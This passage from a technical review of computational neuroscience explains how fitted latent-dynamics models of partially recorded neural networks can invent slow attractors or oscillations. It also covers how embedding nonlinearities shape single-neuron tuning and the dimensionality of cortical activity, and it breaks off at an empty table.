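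Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the units in each network and fitted a linear dynamical system with five latent variables to each recording. Both fits matched the activity closely, and in both the longest time constant was more than 64 times the second longest. This is correct for the line attractor but wrong for the chain. Nair and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state, and they treated a ratio above 2 as a sign of an approximate line attractor.

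A model with five latent variables cannot reproduce a long chain, because a chain's memory lasts only about as many time constants as it has stages. To produce a slow signal, the model needs a self-exciting direction.

#### How hidden units change the fitted weights

To analyse the error, Qian and colleagues used linear teachers with independent noise ξ in every unit:

τ dr/dt = −r + Wr + ξ

Fitting the student is a regression. It predicts τ dr/dt + r for the recorded units from the current activity of those same units, although the true value also depends on the hidden ones. With an unlimited recording and a negligible penalty on large weights, their solution can be written as

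Ŵ = W_oo + W_oh C_ho C_oo⁻¹

W_oo holds the true weights among the observed units, and W_oh holds the weights from hidden units to observed ones. C_oo is the covariance among the observed units, and C_ho is the covariance between the hidden and observed units. The second term replaces the hidden activity with its best linear prediction from the observed activity. Recording for longer does not remove this term.

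The false memory in the chain comes from the second term. Suppose 500 units form a chain with weights of 1, and an experimenter records only the last unit. This unit has no connection to itself, but it receives input from a hidden neighbour, whose activity is best predicted as 0.96 times the recorded unit's own. The student is therefore a unit that excites itself with weight 0.96, which gives it a time constant of 25τ. A small push to the real unit would fade to 37% of its size after τ, but in the student this would take 25τ.

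Low-rank networks can cause the same error. Suppose W = MN and NM = 0, so the latent variables κ = Nr do not excite themselves and only smooth the noise. The latent variables then drive activity along the columns of M, which smooths the noise a second time. A small sample of units gives a poor measurement of κ, so the student reproduces the persistence of activity along M through self-excitation instead. For a rank-one network with strong weights and a random sample of units, the formula gives a longest time constant of about (2/p − 1)τ, where p is the fraction of units recorded, or 39τ at 5%, 3τ at 50% and τ, the correct value, at 100%.

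In simulations with 5% of the units recorded, Qian and colleagues found one false slow direction for a rank-two teacher and two for a rank-three teacher, even though the students reproduced the recorded activity almost perfectly.

This error does not arise when the teacher's weight matrix is symmetric. The student's longest time constant then cannot exceed the teacher's, and the student can recover a nearly perfect line attractor even from a small fraction of the units. A fitted line attractor is by itself weak evidence that the teacher has one, because a feedforward teacher can produce the same fit.

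#### False oscillations in nonlinear networks

A linear student cannot have an eigenvalue above 1, because its activity would grow without limit. With tanh units, saturation stops the growth, so the student can turn a resting state into an unstable point surrounded by new attractors.

Qian and colleagues recorded 5% or 10% of the units in a rank-two tanh network whose activity spirals back to rest after a disturbance. They then fitted student networks to the recordings by four methods, including backpropagation through time, the standard way to train recurrent networks. All four methods produced the wrong attractor structure. Many of the fits overestimated the eigenvalues and had a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that attracts nearby states. The error persisted when the student had 200 extra units to stand in for the unrecorded ones.

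The usual way of choosing the number of latent variables makes such errors more likely. Analysts often take the smallest number that explains a set share of the variance. For the two integrators, that number would be at most two, which rules out the long chain before the fit begins. The rank-one fits of Valente and colleagues call for similar caution. They stayed accurate with only 1% of a decision network's units, but a good match to activity does not show that the fitted time constants are right.

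### How error grows with the latent timescale

Recording only some of the units also causes random error, which is worse for slow variables. For the growth rate of a two-state memory, Dinc and colleagues derived the scaling mentioned earlier. With a latent time constant τ_κ and N_obs recorded units,

relative error ∝ τ_κ / √N_obs

Suppose 1,000 recorded units give a 10% error for a latent variable with a 50-millisecond time constant. If the time constant is 500 milliseconds, the error is 100%, and the analyst cannot tell whether a small displacement grows or shrinks. Reducing the error to 10% again takes 100 times as many units, or 100,000. The error falls faster than this as the recording approaches the whole population.

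Decoding a slow variable is much less demanding than estimating its dynamics. Dinc and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a few thousand neurons can be enough to extract nearly all the linearly available information at a given moment. A recording can therefore give an accurate estimate of the variable's current value but a poor estimate of how it will change.

### Connections inferred from activity

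Inferred connections can be wrong even when every unit is recorded. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) summarises work by Das and Fiete on networks with strong recurrent connections. Activity in these networks is highly correlated, and the usual inference methods find connections between units that are not connected.

Suppose unit A drives unit B, and B drives unit C. A and C are correlated, but a correct model attributes the correlation to B. If C responds to B in a way that the model cannot represent, B cannot account for all of C's activity in the model, and the fit may explain part of the remainder with a false connection from A to C. Some such mismatch is inevitable with real neurons. According to Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020), no amount of data removes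 the resulting bias in inferred connections.

Das and Fiete propose briefly suppressing the network and sampling its activity soon afterwards, while it is still far from its usual state. This could reduce the bias, and because the suppression is a simple input shared across units, the experimenter would not need to control each neuron separately.

Unknown inputs cause a further ambiguity. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* describes a network model of motor cortex in which the recurrent connections and the external inputs can both vary. The fitting error was essentially the same over a large range of connection strengths, from a network with no recurrent connections, where the input produced all of the activity, to one with strong recurrent connections that depended on the direction of movement.

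A similar problem arises in statistical models that explain each neuron's activity by its tuning to outside variables and its coupling to other neurons. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* shows that when different parameter values fit equally well, common estimation procedures give systematically wrong estimates, not just noisier ones. Deciding which parameters to include before estimating their values reduced these errors.

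### Models that cannot express the true dynamics

Even with good recordings, a fit can fail because its latent rule is too simple for the number of latent variables. Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022) tested this in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, using sequential autoencoders, the family that includes LFADS. They simulated the Arneodo system, which is mildly chaotic and has three variables, and generated random spikes from neurons whose firing rates depended on those variables. The autoencoders received only the spikes.

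One version used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network, as its latent rule. The other used a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a feedforward network gives the rate of change of the latent variables:

dκ/dt = W₂ tanh(W₁κ + b₁) + b₂

With three latent variables, the GRU has only 27 recurrent weights. The feedforward network has 128 hidden units and therefore 768 weights, and it can be made larger without adding latent variables. Apart from the leak, the feedforward network's equation has the same form as the latent equation of a low-rank network with 128 units.

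The GRU needed 10 latent variables to reconstruct the firing rates as well as the differential equation did with three, but adding latent variables did not give it the right dynamics. Versteeg and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the fitted latent variables the true ones explained, allowing for a change of basis and a constant shift. This share peaked at 69% for the GRU, with 50 latent variables, and was 94% for the three-variable differential equation. The rest of the GRU's latent activity had no counterpart in the Arneodo system, and the GRU's behaviour near its fixed points was also qualitatively wrong.

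Part of the improvement came from the larger feedforward network and part from predicting a rate of change instead of the next state, which favours smooth trajectories. The differential equation also did better on the Rössler and Lorenz systems. For the Lorenz system, though, five or ten latent variables explained the spikes better than the correct three, so choosing the number by quality of fit would have given too many.

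#### Recent recovery tests

Newer tests use systems that are closer to neural circuits. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) compares models of a simulated zebrafish in which one population of neurons, ePT, drives another, lPT. A model with no information about the wiring largely missed the connections from ePT to lPT and used false recurrent connections within lPT instead. This resembles the error in the chain, where self-excitation replaced input from other units. A second model, which was given the possible connections from ePT to lPT but not their strengths, recovered their signs and the pattern of their strengths.

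The two models also responded differently when pushed to a saturated state. The unconstrained model oscillated, which the true circuit did not, and decayed at the wrong rates. The constrained model closely followed the true circuit. Partial wiring diagrams could therefore improve a fit even if they contain no synaptic strengths.

Low rank is a weaker constraint because it limits the number of latent variables without specifying any connections. Jamkhandi and colleagues found that it helped in their sine-wave test of JEDI. The eigenvalues of the low-rank version followed the input frequency, unlike those of a full-rank version, although both versions had reconstructed a similar network's activity well. Even in the low-rank version, however, the fitted recurrent weights accounted for a rhythm that came from the input.

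*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) applies a recovery test to the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic model of how ion channels produce a neuron's electrical spikes. The fitted models received only the injected current and the voltage, and had to infer the hidden state of the channels. In these tests, a model could recover the hidden states without the right rule for how they change. Adding current pathways to the models made the fitted descriptions more alike but did not show that their dynamics were correct.

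### Different solutions to the same task

Researchers often train a network on a task, work out its latent dynamics and propose that the brain uses the same dynamics. The analysis may be correct for that network, but another network trained on the same task may work differently. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports qualitatively different solutions among networks trained with identical settings. On one task, the networks' reduced dynamics fell into a handful of classes. Activity during the trained stimuli only partly predicted a network's class.

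Huang, Singh and colleagues studied this variation in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024). They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: flip-flop memory, generating sine waves, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and tracking position from speed and direction. For each condition, they trained 50 networks, usually with 128 units each, from different random starting weights, and stopped when the error reached a fixed threshold for the task.

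They compared the networks' dynamics, weights and behaviour. To compare dynamics, they fitted each network's activity with a linear rule that predicts the next step from recent history, then measured the distance between two rules after rotating or reflecting one to match the other as closely as possible. To compare weights, they relabelled the units to make two weight matrices as similar as possible, then measured the distance between the matrices. To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial (or of the delay, in the comparison task) and measured how much the error varied across networks.

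Huang and colleagues split each network's trajectories into two sets and measured the dynamical distance between them to find out how large a distance could arise by chance. The distances between different networks were on average about ten times larger. The networks therefore differed in their dynamics, even though they had learned the tasks about equally well.

They then varied four properties of the tasks and networks. The table shows how an increase in each one changed the variation between networks.

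| Increase in | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Less | More | Less |
| Feature learning | Less | More | More |
| Network size | Less | Less | Less |
| Penalty on rank or number of connections | Less | Less | Less |

Tasks were more complex when they had more input and output channels, a longer delay or an additional output. Hard tasks leave fewer workable dynamics, but they also move the weights further from their random initial values, so the final weights differ more between networks. In feature learning, training reshapes a network's internal activity instead of relying mostly on its initial random patterns. Feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike on the trained task but also seemed to cause overfitting, which would explain why their behaviour varied more on longer trials.

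On a complex task, latent dynamics are a better target for interpretation than individual weights. Comparing network sizes requires some care, however, because larger networks normally do less feature learning. Huang and colleagues rescaled the weights and learning rates to keep feature learning roughly constant. Without this rescaling, as in ordinary training, a larger network can have less consistent dynamics.

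Trained networks may also resemble one another because the training method favours certain solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trains networks one after another and penalises each new network if its activity can be linearly predicted from that of the earlier ones. The resulting networks solved standard neuroscience tasks without using fixed-point attractors or slow manifolds to keep track of information, and tended to hold it in directions of activity that changed over time. Some performed better than the usual solutions under difficult conditions outside the training range. So even if 50 ordinary networks all use fixed points, the task may not require them, and a brain could use something else.

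### Checking a fitted model

An analyst who finds a line attractor can check the result by simulating both a real line attractor and a feedforward chain, matching the experiment's number of recorded units, noise and trial lengths. If the fitting method returns a line attractor for both, the original result does not distinguish between them. This test takes little effort and covers the whole procedure, including the choice of how many latent variables to use.

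Refitting the model to fewer units is another quick check. In the rank-one example above, reducing the recorded fraction from 5% to 2.5% lengthens the false time constant from 39τ to 79τ. With a symmetric teacher, the fitted time constant can never exceed the true one, however few units are recorded. A time constant that keeps growing as the analyst removes units is therefore a warning sign that the fitted dynamics may be wrong.

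Repeated training shows which features depend on the random starting weights. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found that networks trained on the same task and objective developed several different internal structures. The relative independence of the population that produced the slow theta rhythm was largely preserved across runs, so it is a safer finding than a feature seen in one network. But fits can also agree because they share a bias. All four methods that Qian and colleagues tried on the rank-two network got its attractors wrong.

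Perturbing the network provides stronger evidence. O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues stimulated neurons in motor cortex with light and compared the responses with model predictions. According to Qian and colleagues, models with unrestricted weights did not readily predict the responses, while low-rank models captured the activity's fast return to a low-dimensional subspace. Vinograd and colleagues used similar perturbations in the hypothalamus in 2024 and reported causal evidence for a line attractor there.

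Recordings made during stimulation can also be used to fit the model. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which recordings with and without stimulation determine the latent variables up to an invertible linear transformation and a constant shift. One condition is that different latent states produce different expected recordings. In the study's recordings from electrodes inside the human brain, stimulation saturated the electrodes at the stimulated sites, so the analysis excluded those channels.

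It is not yet clear how precisely an experimenter must target stimulation to tell a line attractor from a feedforward chain. The fitted model predicts what happens after a push along its slow latent direction, but many patterns of stimulation across neurons can produce the same change in the latent variables. If the model is wrong about the hidden units, those patterns may have different effects in the brain.

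## What linear embeddings get wrong about single-unit tuning

A model can have the right latent dynamics and still describe individual units badly. For example, it may assign a unit a linear response to a latent variable when the real response has a threshold or a peak. Dinc and colleagues raise this as one of two objections to common models of latent dynamics; the other concerns the dimension of population activity.

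### The objection

They direct it at models in which the activity is a weighted sum of the latent variables plus a constant:

r = Mκ + d

Switching linear dynamical systems have this form, and Dinc and colleagues group the latent circuit and the current form of low-rank networks with them. They argue that every neuron's firing rate in such models must steadily rise or fall with κ, in a direction set by its weights, so the models cannot explain more complex tuning.

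The derivation takes one line. If κ_p changes while the other latent variables stay fixed, the activity of unit i changes at the rate

∂r_i/∂κ_p = M_ip

which is the same everywhere. The tuning curve is therefore a straight line. A unit with a threshold would need a slope that starts at zero and becomes positive, a saturating unit would need one that returns to zero, and a peak would need one that changes sign. The latent variables also cannot interact, because a change in κ₁ has the same effect whatever the value of κ₂.

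Requiring tuning curves to be straight is stricter than requiring them to be monotone (only rising or only falling), so a model that allows curved tuning may still be limited to monotone curves.

### Tuning curves from embedding weights

Dinc and colleagues propose the rate form as an alternative. As described earlier, when the latent variables change slowly compared with τ, each unit's activity settles close to its drive, where the leak balances it. Without input or bias, the tuning curve of unit i is therefore

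r_i(κ) = f(Σ_p M_ip κ_p)

Any bias the unit has goes inside the brackets. For noisy units, the formula describes an average over many trials, which is how experimenters usually measure tuning.

How slowly κ must change depends on the accuracy required. If units have a time constant of 10 milliseconds, their activity lags κ by about 10 milliseconds. If κ takes two seconds to move from −1 to 1, it changes by only 0.01 during the lag, and the formula is accurate. If it takes 40 milliseconds, it changes by 0.5. A curve measured while κ rises would then lie about 0.5 to the right of the formula's curve, and one measured while κ falls would lie about 0.5 to the left.

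### Thresholds and saturation without peaks

The slope of the new tuning curve is

∂r_i/∂κ_p = M_ip f′(Σ_q M_iq κ_q)

For tanh, f′ is positive everywhere, so the slope has the same sign as M_ip at every point. The same argument applies along any straight line through latent space. Single-unit tuning is therefore monotone in the tanh networks that Dinc and colleagues use in their simulations, as it is in the models they criticise.

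In these networks, the slope of a unit's response to a latent variable can vary, which allows saturation, thresholds and interactions between latent variables. For a unit with embedding weights (1, 1), raising κ₁ from 0 to 1 increases its activity by 0.76 when κ₂ is 0, but by only 0.03 when κ₂ is 2. The decision network that Valente and colleagues analysed used this kind of saturation to ignore the irrelevant feature.

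The table gives the activity of four units at five values of a single latent variable.

| Unit | κ = −2 | κ = −1 | κ = 0 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 0.5κ | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Saturating: tanh(2κ) | −1.00 | −0.96 | 0 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Threshold: tanh(2κ − 2) | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Peaked: ½[tanh(2κ + 2) − tanh(2κ − 2)] | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

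The threshold unit needs its bias of −2 to switch at a value other than κ = 0. With one latent variable and no biases, every tanh unit responds most steeply at κ = 0.

#### Units with several input currents

The peaked unit is not monotone, and no choice of weights and bias could produce its curve from a single tanh. It combines two input currents, 2κ + 2 and 2κ − 2, each with its own nonlinearity. Dinc and colleagues define a general class of such networks:

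τ dr_i/dt = −r_i + f_i(u, z_i⁽¹⁾, z_i⁽²⁾, …)

Each current z⁽ʲ⁾ = W⁽ʲ⁾r + b⁽ʲ⁾ has its own weight matrix, and f_i can combine the currents in any way. The separate currents are meant to account for dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, which may process those inputs in ways that one weighted sum cannot capture.

The latent dynamics remain closed. If each W⁽ʲ⁾ factors as M⁽ʲ⁾N⁽ʲ⁾, the drive depends on the activity only through the weighted sums N⁽ʲ⁾r, which are the latent variables. Their number is at most the total rank of the weight matrices. In the peaked unit, both currents carry the same latent variable, so K is still 1. Whether a network of this class can approximate any latent dynamics depends on the functions f_i.

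With one latent variable, a second current is not needed, since a single current z = 2κ and the non-monotone function ½[tanh(z + 2) − tanh(z − 2)] give the same curve. With two latent variables, the number of currents matters. A unit with one current has constant activity along each straight line in the latent plane where its weighted sum is constant, so its peak is a long ridge. For example, applying the peaked curve from the table to κ₁ alone gives an activity of 0.96 at both the origin and (0, 2). A unit that receives κ₁ and κ₂ as separate currents can multiply two such curves, which gives an activity of 0.93 at the origin and 0.02 at both (2, 0) and (0, 2). This resembles the activity of a place cell, which fires when an animal is in one particular spot in its surroundings.

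#### A second latent variable that moves with the first

Ordinary tanh units can also produce a peak if the network has another latent variable. Take two units with activities tanh(2κ₁ + 2) and tanh(2κ₁ − 2), and let κ₂ be half their difference. Since κ₂ is a weighted sum of activity, the encoding is still linear, and κ₂ obeys

τ dκ₂/dt = −κ₂ + ½[tanh(2κ₁ + 2) − tanh(2κ₁ − 2)]

When κ₁ changes slowly, κ₂ follows the peaked row of the table. An added third unit with activity tanh(2κ₂) then has activity 0.04, 0.76, 0.96, 0.76 and 0.04 at the five values of κ₁ in the table. Its activity rises steadily with κ₂ and does not depend directly on κ₁, but a plot of its activity against κ₁ would show a peak. This construction requires a network of rank two instead of rank one.

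### Tuning to external variables

Experimenters usually measure tuning against something they can observe, such as the angle of a stimulus or the position of an animal. As an external variable s changes, the latent variables trace a path κ(s), and the slope of the tuning curve is

dr_i/ds = f′ × Σ_p M_ip dκ_p/ds

with f′ = 1 for a linear embedding. If f always rises, the activity can peak only where the path runs at right angles to the unit's embedding weights. On a straight path this never happens, unless the unit is flat along the whole path. A curved path can produce a peak even when the embedding is linear.

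The simplest case is a circle, κ = (cos ψ, sin ψ). A linear unit with embedding weights (0.6, 0.8) has activity

0.6 cos ψ + 0.8 sin ψ = cos(ψ − 53°)

so it peaks at 53° and is lowest at 233°. Other weights give other preferred angles, so a linear embedding can cover the whole circle with peaked units.

However, these peaks all have the same shape and are 180° wide at half height. A monotone nonlinearity can sharpen them. If the unit's activity is max(0, cos(ψ − 53°) − 0.5), it is silent until the weighted sum exceeds 0.5, and the peak stays at 53° but narrows to 83°. No increasing function can move the peak or split it in two. A visual neuron that responds equally to gratings drifting in opposite directions has two peaks, so it would need either a non-monotone f or further latent variables such as cos 2ψ and sin 2ψ.

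Latent variables like these appear in recordings. Schmutz and colleagues fitted a model to the responses of mouse visual cortex to drifting gratings and found latent variables that resembled the sine and cosine of the stimulus angle. The standard model of simple cells predicts the same pattern.

The latent circuit can produce non-monotone tuning in another way, because its nonlinearity acts on the nodes. Let c be the strength of motion, positive for rightward and negative for leftward. Suppose the right-motion node has activity max(0, c) and the left-motion node max(0, −c). A unit with an embedding weight of 0.5 on both nodes then has activity 0.5 at c = 1, 0 at c = 0 and 0.5 at c = −1. Its tuning to motion is V-shaped even though the embedding is linear in the nodes. Langdon and Engel list the embedding, the mixing of inputs and the interactions between nodes as three sources of varied responses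 in their model.

### Which variable is compared with the recording

In the current form, once the remainder has decayed, the pre-activation is x = Mκ + Bv + b, which is linear in κ. The unit's output is f(x). With no input, this gives

r_i = f(Σ_p M_ip κ_p + b_i)

which is the tuning curve that Dinc and colleagues offer as the alternative, with the bias included. Their objection applies to the current form only because they call x the activity and compare it with the recorded activity. Comparing f(x) with the recording removes the difference, as the equivalence of the two forms would suggest.

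Whether to compare recordings with x or f(x) depends on the measurement. Spike counts and calcium imaging are closer to f(x), the neuron's output. An electrode inside a cell measures its voltage, which is closer to x. Schmutz and colleagues suggest that the pre-activations in their model may estimate the voltage below the threshold for spiking, and that imaging the voltage of many neurons at once could test this.

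LINT uses tanh(x) as a unit's activity, so its units can saturate. The objection applies more strongly to switching linear systems and the latent circuit when they are fitted to firing rates, because neither has a nonlinearity after the weighted sum. Models of spikes often make the firing rate an exponential function of a weighted sum. Such a rate curves upward and cannot be negative, but it never saturates or peaks along a latent variable.

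### How much linear embeddings leave unexplained

In trained networks the loss can be small. In the 50-unit decision network that Langdon and Engel examined, the first eight principal components captured 97.9% of the variance, which is about the most that any linear embedding with eight latent variables could explain. The latent circuit came close to this limit. But these figures pool all the units, so a poor fit to a unit whose activity varies little might not affect the total much.

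In the monkey recordings, the latent circuit's subspace captured only a small share of the variance. The recordings also contain noise and activity unrelated to the task, so the rest of the variance is not necessarily due to nonlinear tuning.

#### Simulated neurons with known tuning

Simulations can isolate the effect of the embedding. In *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts*, Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023) simulated 12 neurons that responded to the three variables of the Arneodo system. The neurons had sigmoid (S-shaped) tuning curves that ranged from almost straight to almost a step. They then fitted the spikes with models that used the same kind of latent rule but different maps from the latent variables to the firing rates.

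The "linear" map made the logarithm of the firing rate a weighted sum, so its tuning curves were exponential and could not reproduce the sigmoidal ones. This also made the inferred latent variables less accurate. The true variables explained 70% of the variance in the fitted ones, compared with 89% when the map was a feedforward network. The linear version also missed the rotation around one of the three fixed points. A wrong assumption about tuning can therefore distort the inferred dynamics, which is more serious than fitting a few neurons poorly.

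Flexible maps can also cause problems. A feedforward network, for example, can give the same firing rates for different latent states, so the model can produce latent activity that affects no neuron. When Versteeg and colleagues allowed more than three latent variables, the accuracy of the version with a feedforward network fell quickly. They solved this by using a map made of small, reversible steps. This map is approximately injective, meaning that different latent states give different firing rates. The version with this map reached 93% accuracy with three latent variables and remained accurate with more.

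#### Motor and visual cortex

The same researchers fitted models to recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of a monkey that reached around obstacles. They scored each model on how well it predicted the spikes of 35 neurons left out of its input. The reversible map scored 0.333 bits per spike with 10 latent variables, while the linear map scored 0.287 with 25. But a version of LFADS with 100 latent dimensions beat both, even though it also passes a weighted sum through an exponential.

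A linear embedding can make up for its simple tuning curves with extra latent variables. Any curve in κ₁ is a weighted sum of enough other curves in κ₁, and a model can treat each of those other curves as a latent variable. The predictions improve, but the extra variables may have no separate role in the computation.

Schmutz and colleagues measured how many fewer latent variables are needed when a model includes a monotone nonlinearity. They predicted the activity of 1,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex from that of 500 others, using two models. The nonlinear model predicted each neuron's activity by applying a threshold and a power function to a weighted sum of the latent variables, while the other model was entirely linear. To reach 95% of the explainable variance in responses to gratings, the nonlinear model needed 5.5 latent variables on average and the linear one 13.9. For activity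 without a stimulus, they needed 7.0 and 7.5, so the nonlinearity made little difference.

#### Neurons tuned to a decision

Neither comparison shows the shapes of individual tuning curves. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues, 2025) estimated them directly. Two monkeys judged whether a checkerboard had more red or more green squares and touched the matching target. The model had a single latent variable that moved under a force and noise until it reached the boundary for one of the two choices. Each neuron's firing rate could be any smooth function of that variable, and the fit estimated the force and all the tuning functions together from the spikes.

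Many neurons had curved tuning functions of various shapes, and replacing these with straight-line approximations significantly lowered the likelihood of the spikes. Monotone curves could also produce this result, since a threshold or saturation could make a straight line fit poorly. The average firing rates are better evidence that some tuning curves have peaks. If the decision variable drifts toward a choice and tuning is monotone, a neuron's average rate should ramp up or down over the trial, but the rates of many recorded neurons did not.

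If one latent variable had a linear embedding, every fitted tuning function would be a straight line, and a single principal component would explain all their variance. The first component explained 56.0%, so a linear embedding of one variable would leave at least 44% unexplained. The next two components explained 26.8% and 5.2%.

In single-neuron fits, the model explained a median of 28% of the variation in spike times for one monkey and 20% for the other. Most of the remaining variation seems to come from irregular spiking, because it correlated closely with a separate estimate of that irregularity (0.80 and 0.73). The results cover only neurons that the researchers selected for high firing rates, enough trials and above-median selectivity for the choice.

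Genkin and colleagues object, much as Dinc and colleagues do, that earlier methods assume a "rigid monotonic relationship" between latent states and firing rates, and therefore need more latent dimensions. Earlier linear analyses had often found that the direction of activity encoding the choice rotates during a trial. Genkin and colleagues attribute this rotation to fitting a series of straight lines to a curved path.

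Their own network model shows that such tuning does not require unusual units. The model has rank-two connections, and each unit applies a nonlinearity to its synaptic current. During a decision, the two latent variables move together along a nearly one-dimensional path, so a single decision variable can specify the state. The units have diverse nonlinear tuning to that variable, for the same reason as in the example with κ₂ above.

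A model with one latent variable and peaked tuning curves can describe the same activity as a model with two latent variables, κ₁ and κ₂, and monotone tuning curves. The one-variable model is convenient as long as the network stays on its usual path. Stimulation that changed κ₂ but not κ₁ would distinguish the two models, because the one-variable model cannot represent the resulting state.

### Sparse and mixed selectivity

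If each latent variable matches one task variable, the embedding weights also determine a unit's selectivity. A unit with a single nonzero entry in its row of M is tuned to one task variable, which Dinc and colleagues call sparse coding, and a unit with several has mixed selectivity. The encoding weights do not appear in the tuning formula, so one cannot tell from a unit's tuning whether it influences the latent variables.

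In the trained two-bit flip-flop network, Dinc and colleagues slightly changed the embedding weights but not the encoding weights. Most units changed their tuning, and some, including unit 59, became mixed-selective.

Jazayeri and Ostojic describe the same distinction geometrically. If separate groups of neurons encode separate variables, each variable moves the activity within the subspace spanned by its own group. With mixed selectivity, the directions in which the variables move the activity no longer line up with the axes of individual neurons.

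As shown earlier, whether a unit looks sparse or mixed-selective depends on the basis chosen for the latent variables. Any K units with linearly independent embedding weights can be made sparse at once by using each unit's weighted sum of the original latent variables as a new latent variable. We therefore learn nothing about a rank-two network from finding two sparse units in it.

Many sparse units are more informative. If 100 units in a rank-two network are all sparse in some basis, their embedding weights lie along just two lines through the origin. A change of basis can alter the directions of those lines but not their number. If each unit's weights lie on a different line through the origin, no basis can make more than two units sparse. An analyst can look for this structure by plotting each unit's embedding weights as a point, without interpreting the latent variables.

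The difference between linear and nonlinear mixing does not depend on the basis either. Suppose the four memories of a two-bit network lie at κ₁ = ±1 and κ₂ = ±1. If the embedding is linear, the sum of a unit's activity over the two memories whose signs agree must equal the sum over the two whose signs differ. A tanh unit with embedding weights (2, 2) and a bias of −2 violates this rule. Its activity is 0.96 when both signs are positive, −1.00 when both are negative and −0.96 when they differ, so the sums are −0.04 for the memories whose signs agree and −1.93 for the others. An experimenter can apply the same test to average firing rates without fitting any weights, as long as the four memories form a parallelogram in latent space.

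## How few latent variables can produce high-dimensional activity

Dinc and colleagues' second objection to linear embeddings is that they limit the dimensionality of the whole population's activity. If the activity is a weighted sum of K latent variables plus a constant, it fills at most K dimensions, however many units the network has. Activity in the mouse cortex fills far more dimensions than a small K would allow, and the number keeps rising as researchers record more neurons. The cortex may use many latent variables, or it may use only a few, with a nonlinear embedding that bends the activity through many dimensions.

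### Slowly falling variance in the mouse cortex

Stringer and colleagues published the best-known evidence in 2019. They showed mice 2,800 natural images, each twice, while recording about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex with a microscope (described in Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*). To separate responses to the images from noise, they measured how much of the variance along each principal component recurred at the second showing.

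The variance of the n-th component fell roughly as a power law, n^(−α). According to Schmutz and colleagues, the exponent α was about 1.04 for natural images, and another study found 1.14 for spontaneous activity, recorded without a stimulus. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in macaques too, though from only 166 neurons.

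An exponent near 1 means that the later components together hold much of the variance. If the variance fell exactly as 1/n over 10,000 components, the first ten would hold 30% of it, and reaching 80% would take about 1,400 components. With a million components, it would take about 56,000. A flat embedding of ten latent variables would have no variance after the tenth component, apart from noise.

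If the variance fell much more slowly, similar images would no longer produce similar responses. *Building population models for large-scale neural recordings* (2021) summarises the result by describing the responses as about as high-dimensional as they can be while still varying smoothly.

In 2024, Manley and colleagues reported recordings of up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex. According to Dinc and colleagues, the measured dimension of the activity kept growing with the number of neurons, and about half of the variance lay in dimensions uncorrelated with the animal's behaviour.

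### One latent variable and many thresholds

Dinc and colleagues prove that even a single latent variable can fill every available dimension. Let κ lie between 0 and 1 and change slowly, so that each unit's activity follows its tuning curve. Give unit i the activity

r_i = f(κ − (i − 1)/D)

where f is zero for negative or zero input and positive otherwise. All the units have the same embedding weight, but each switches on at a different value of κ. The table shows four units that pass positive input unchanged.

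| κ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Each row has an active unit that was silent in all the rows above, so no row is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The four states therefore span four dimensions. The same argument works for any number of units, so the states of D units span D dimensions even though κ alone determines the whole state.

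The thresholds can also be useful for computation, because a weighted sum of these units' activity can produce any piecewise-linear function of κ that starts at zero and bends only at the thresholds. The encoding weights can therefore give κ a wide range of dynamics without changing any tuning curve.

However, the proof counts every dimension equally, even those with very little variance. For a large population of these units, with κ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first principal component holds 96% of the variance and the first two hold 99%. An experimenter would probably call this activity one-dimensional. If each unit instead jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold, the variance of the n-th component falls as 1/n². The first component then holds 61% of the variance, and it takes twelve components to reach 95%. Explaining the cortical recordings requires variance that falls slowly from one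 component to the next, which is a stronger condition than a high strict dimension.

### The spectrum of the ring network

The recurrent dynamics of Schmutz and colleagues' rank-two ring network, described earlier, produce such a slow fall. As the network's two latent variables circle the origin at a steady speed, each unit outputs 1 for half of every turn and 0 for the other half.

Before the step nonlinearity, each unit's pre-activation is a cosine wave, and two dimensions contain all of these waves. The step turns each cosine into a square wave. If φ is the angle between κ and the unit's position on the ring, the square wave is

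½ + (2/π)(cos φ − ⅓ cos 3φ + ⅕ cos 5φ − …)

Each term needs two dimensions of its own, one for a sine and one for a cosine, and the series never ends. In a very large network, the components therefore come in pairs, and each component in a pair holds a share of the variance equal to

4/(π²m²), with m = 1, 3, 5, …

This is a power law with exponent 2. The first pair of components holds 81% of the variance and the second adds 9%. The first eight components hold 94.96%. Reaching 95% takes nine components, or ten if pairs are kept whole, and reaching 99% takes 41.

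The next table compares the number of components needed in several large populations.

| Activity | Latent variables | For 80% | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
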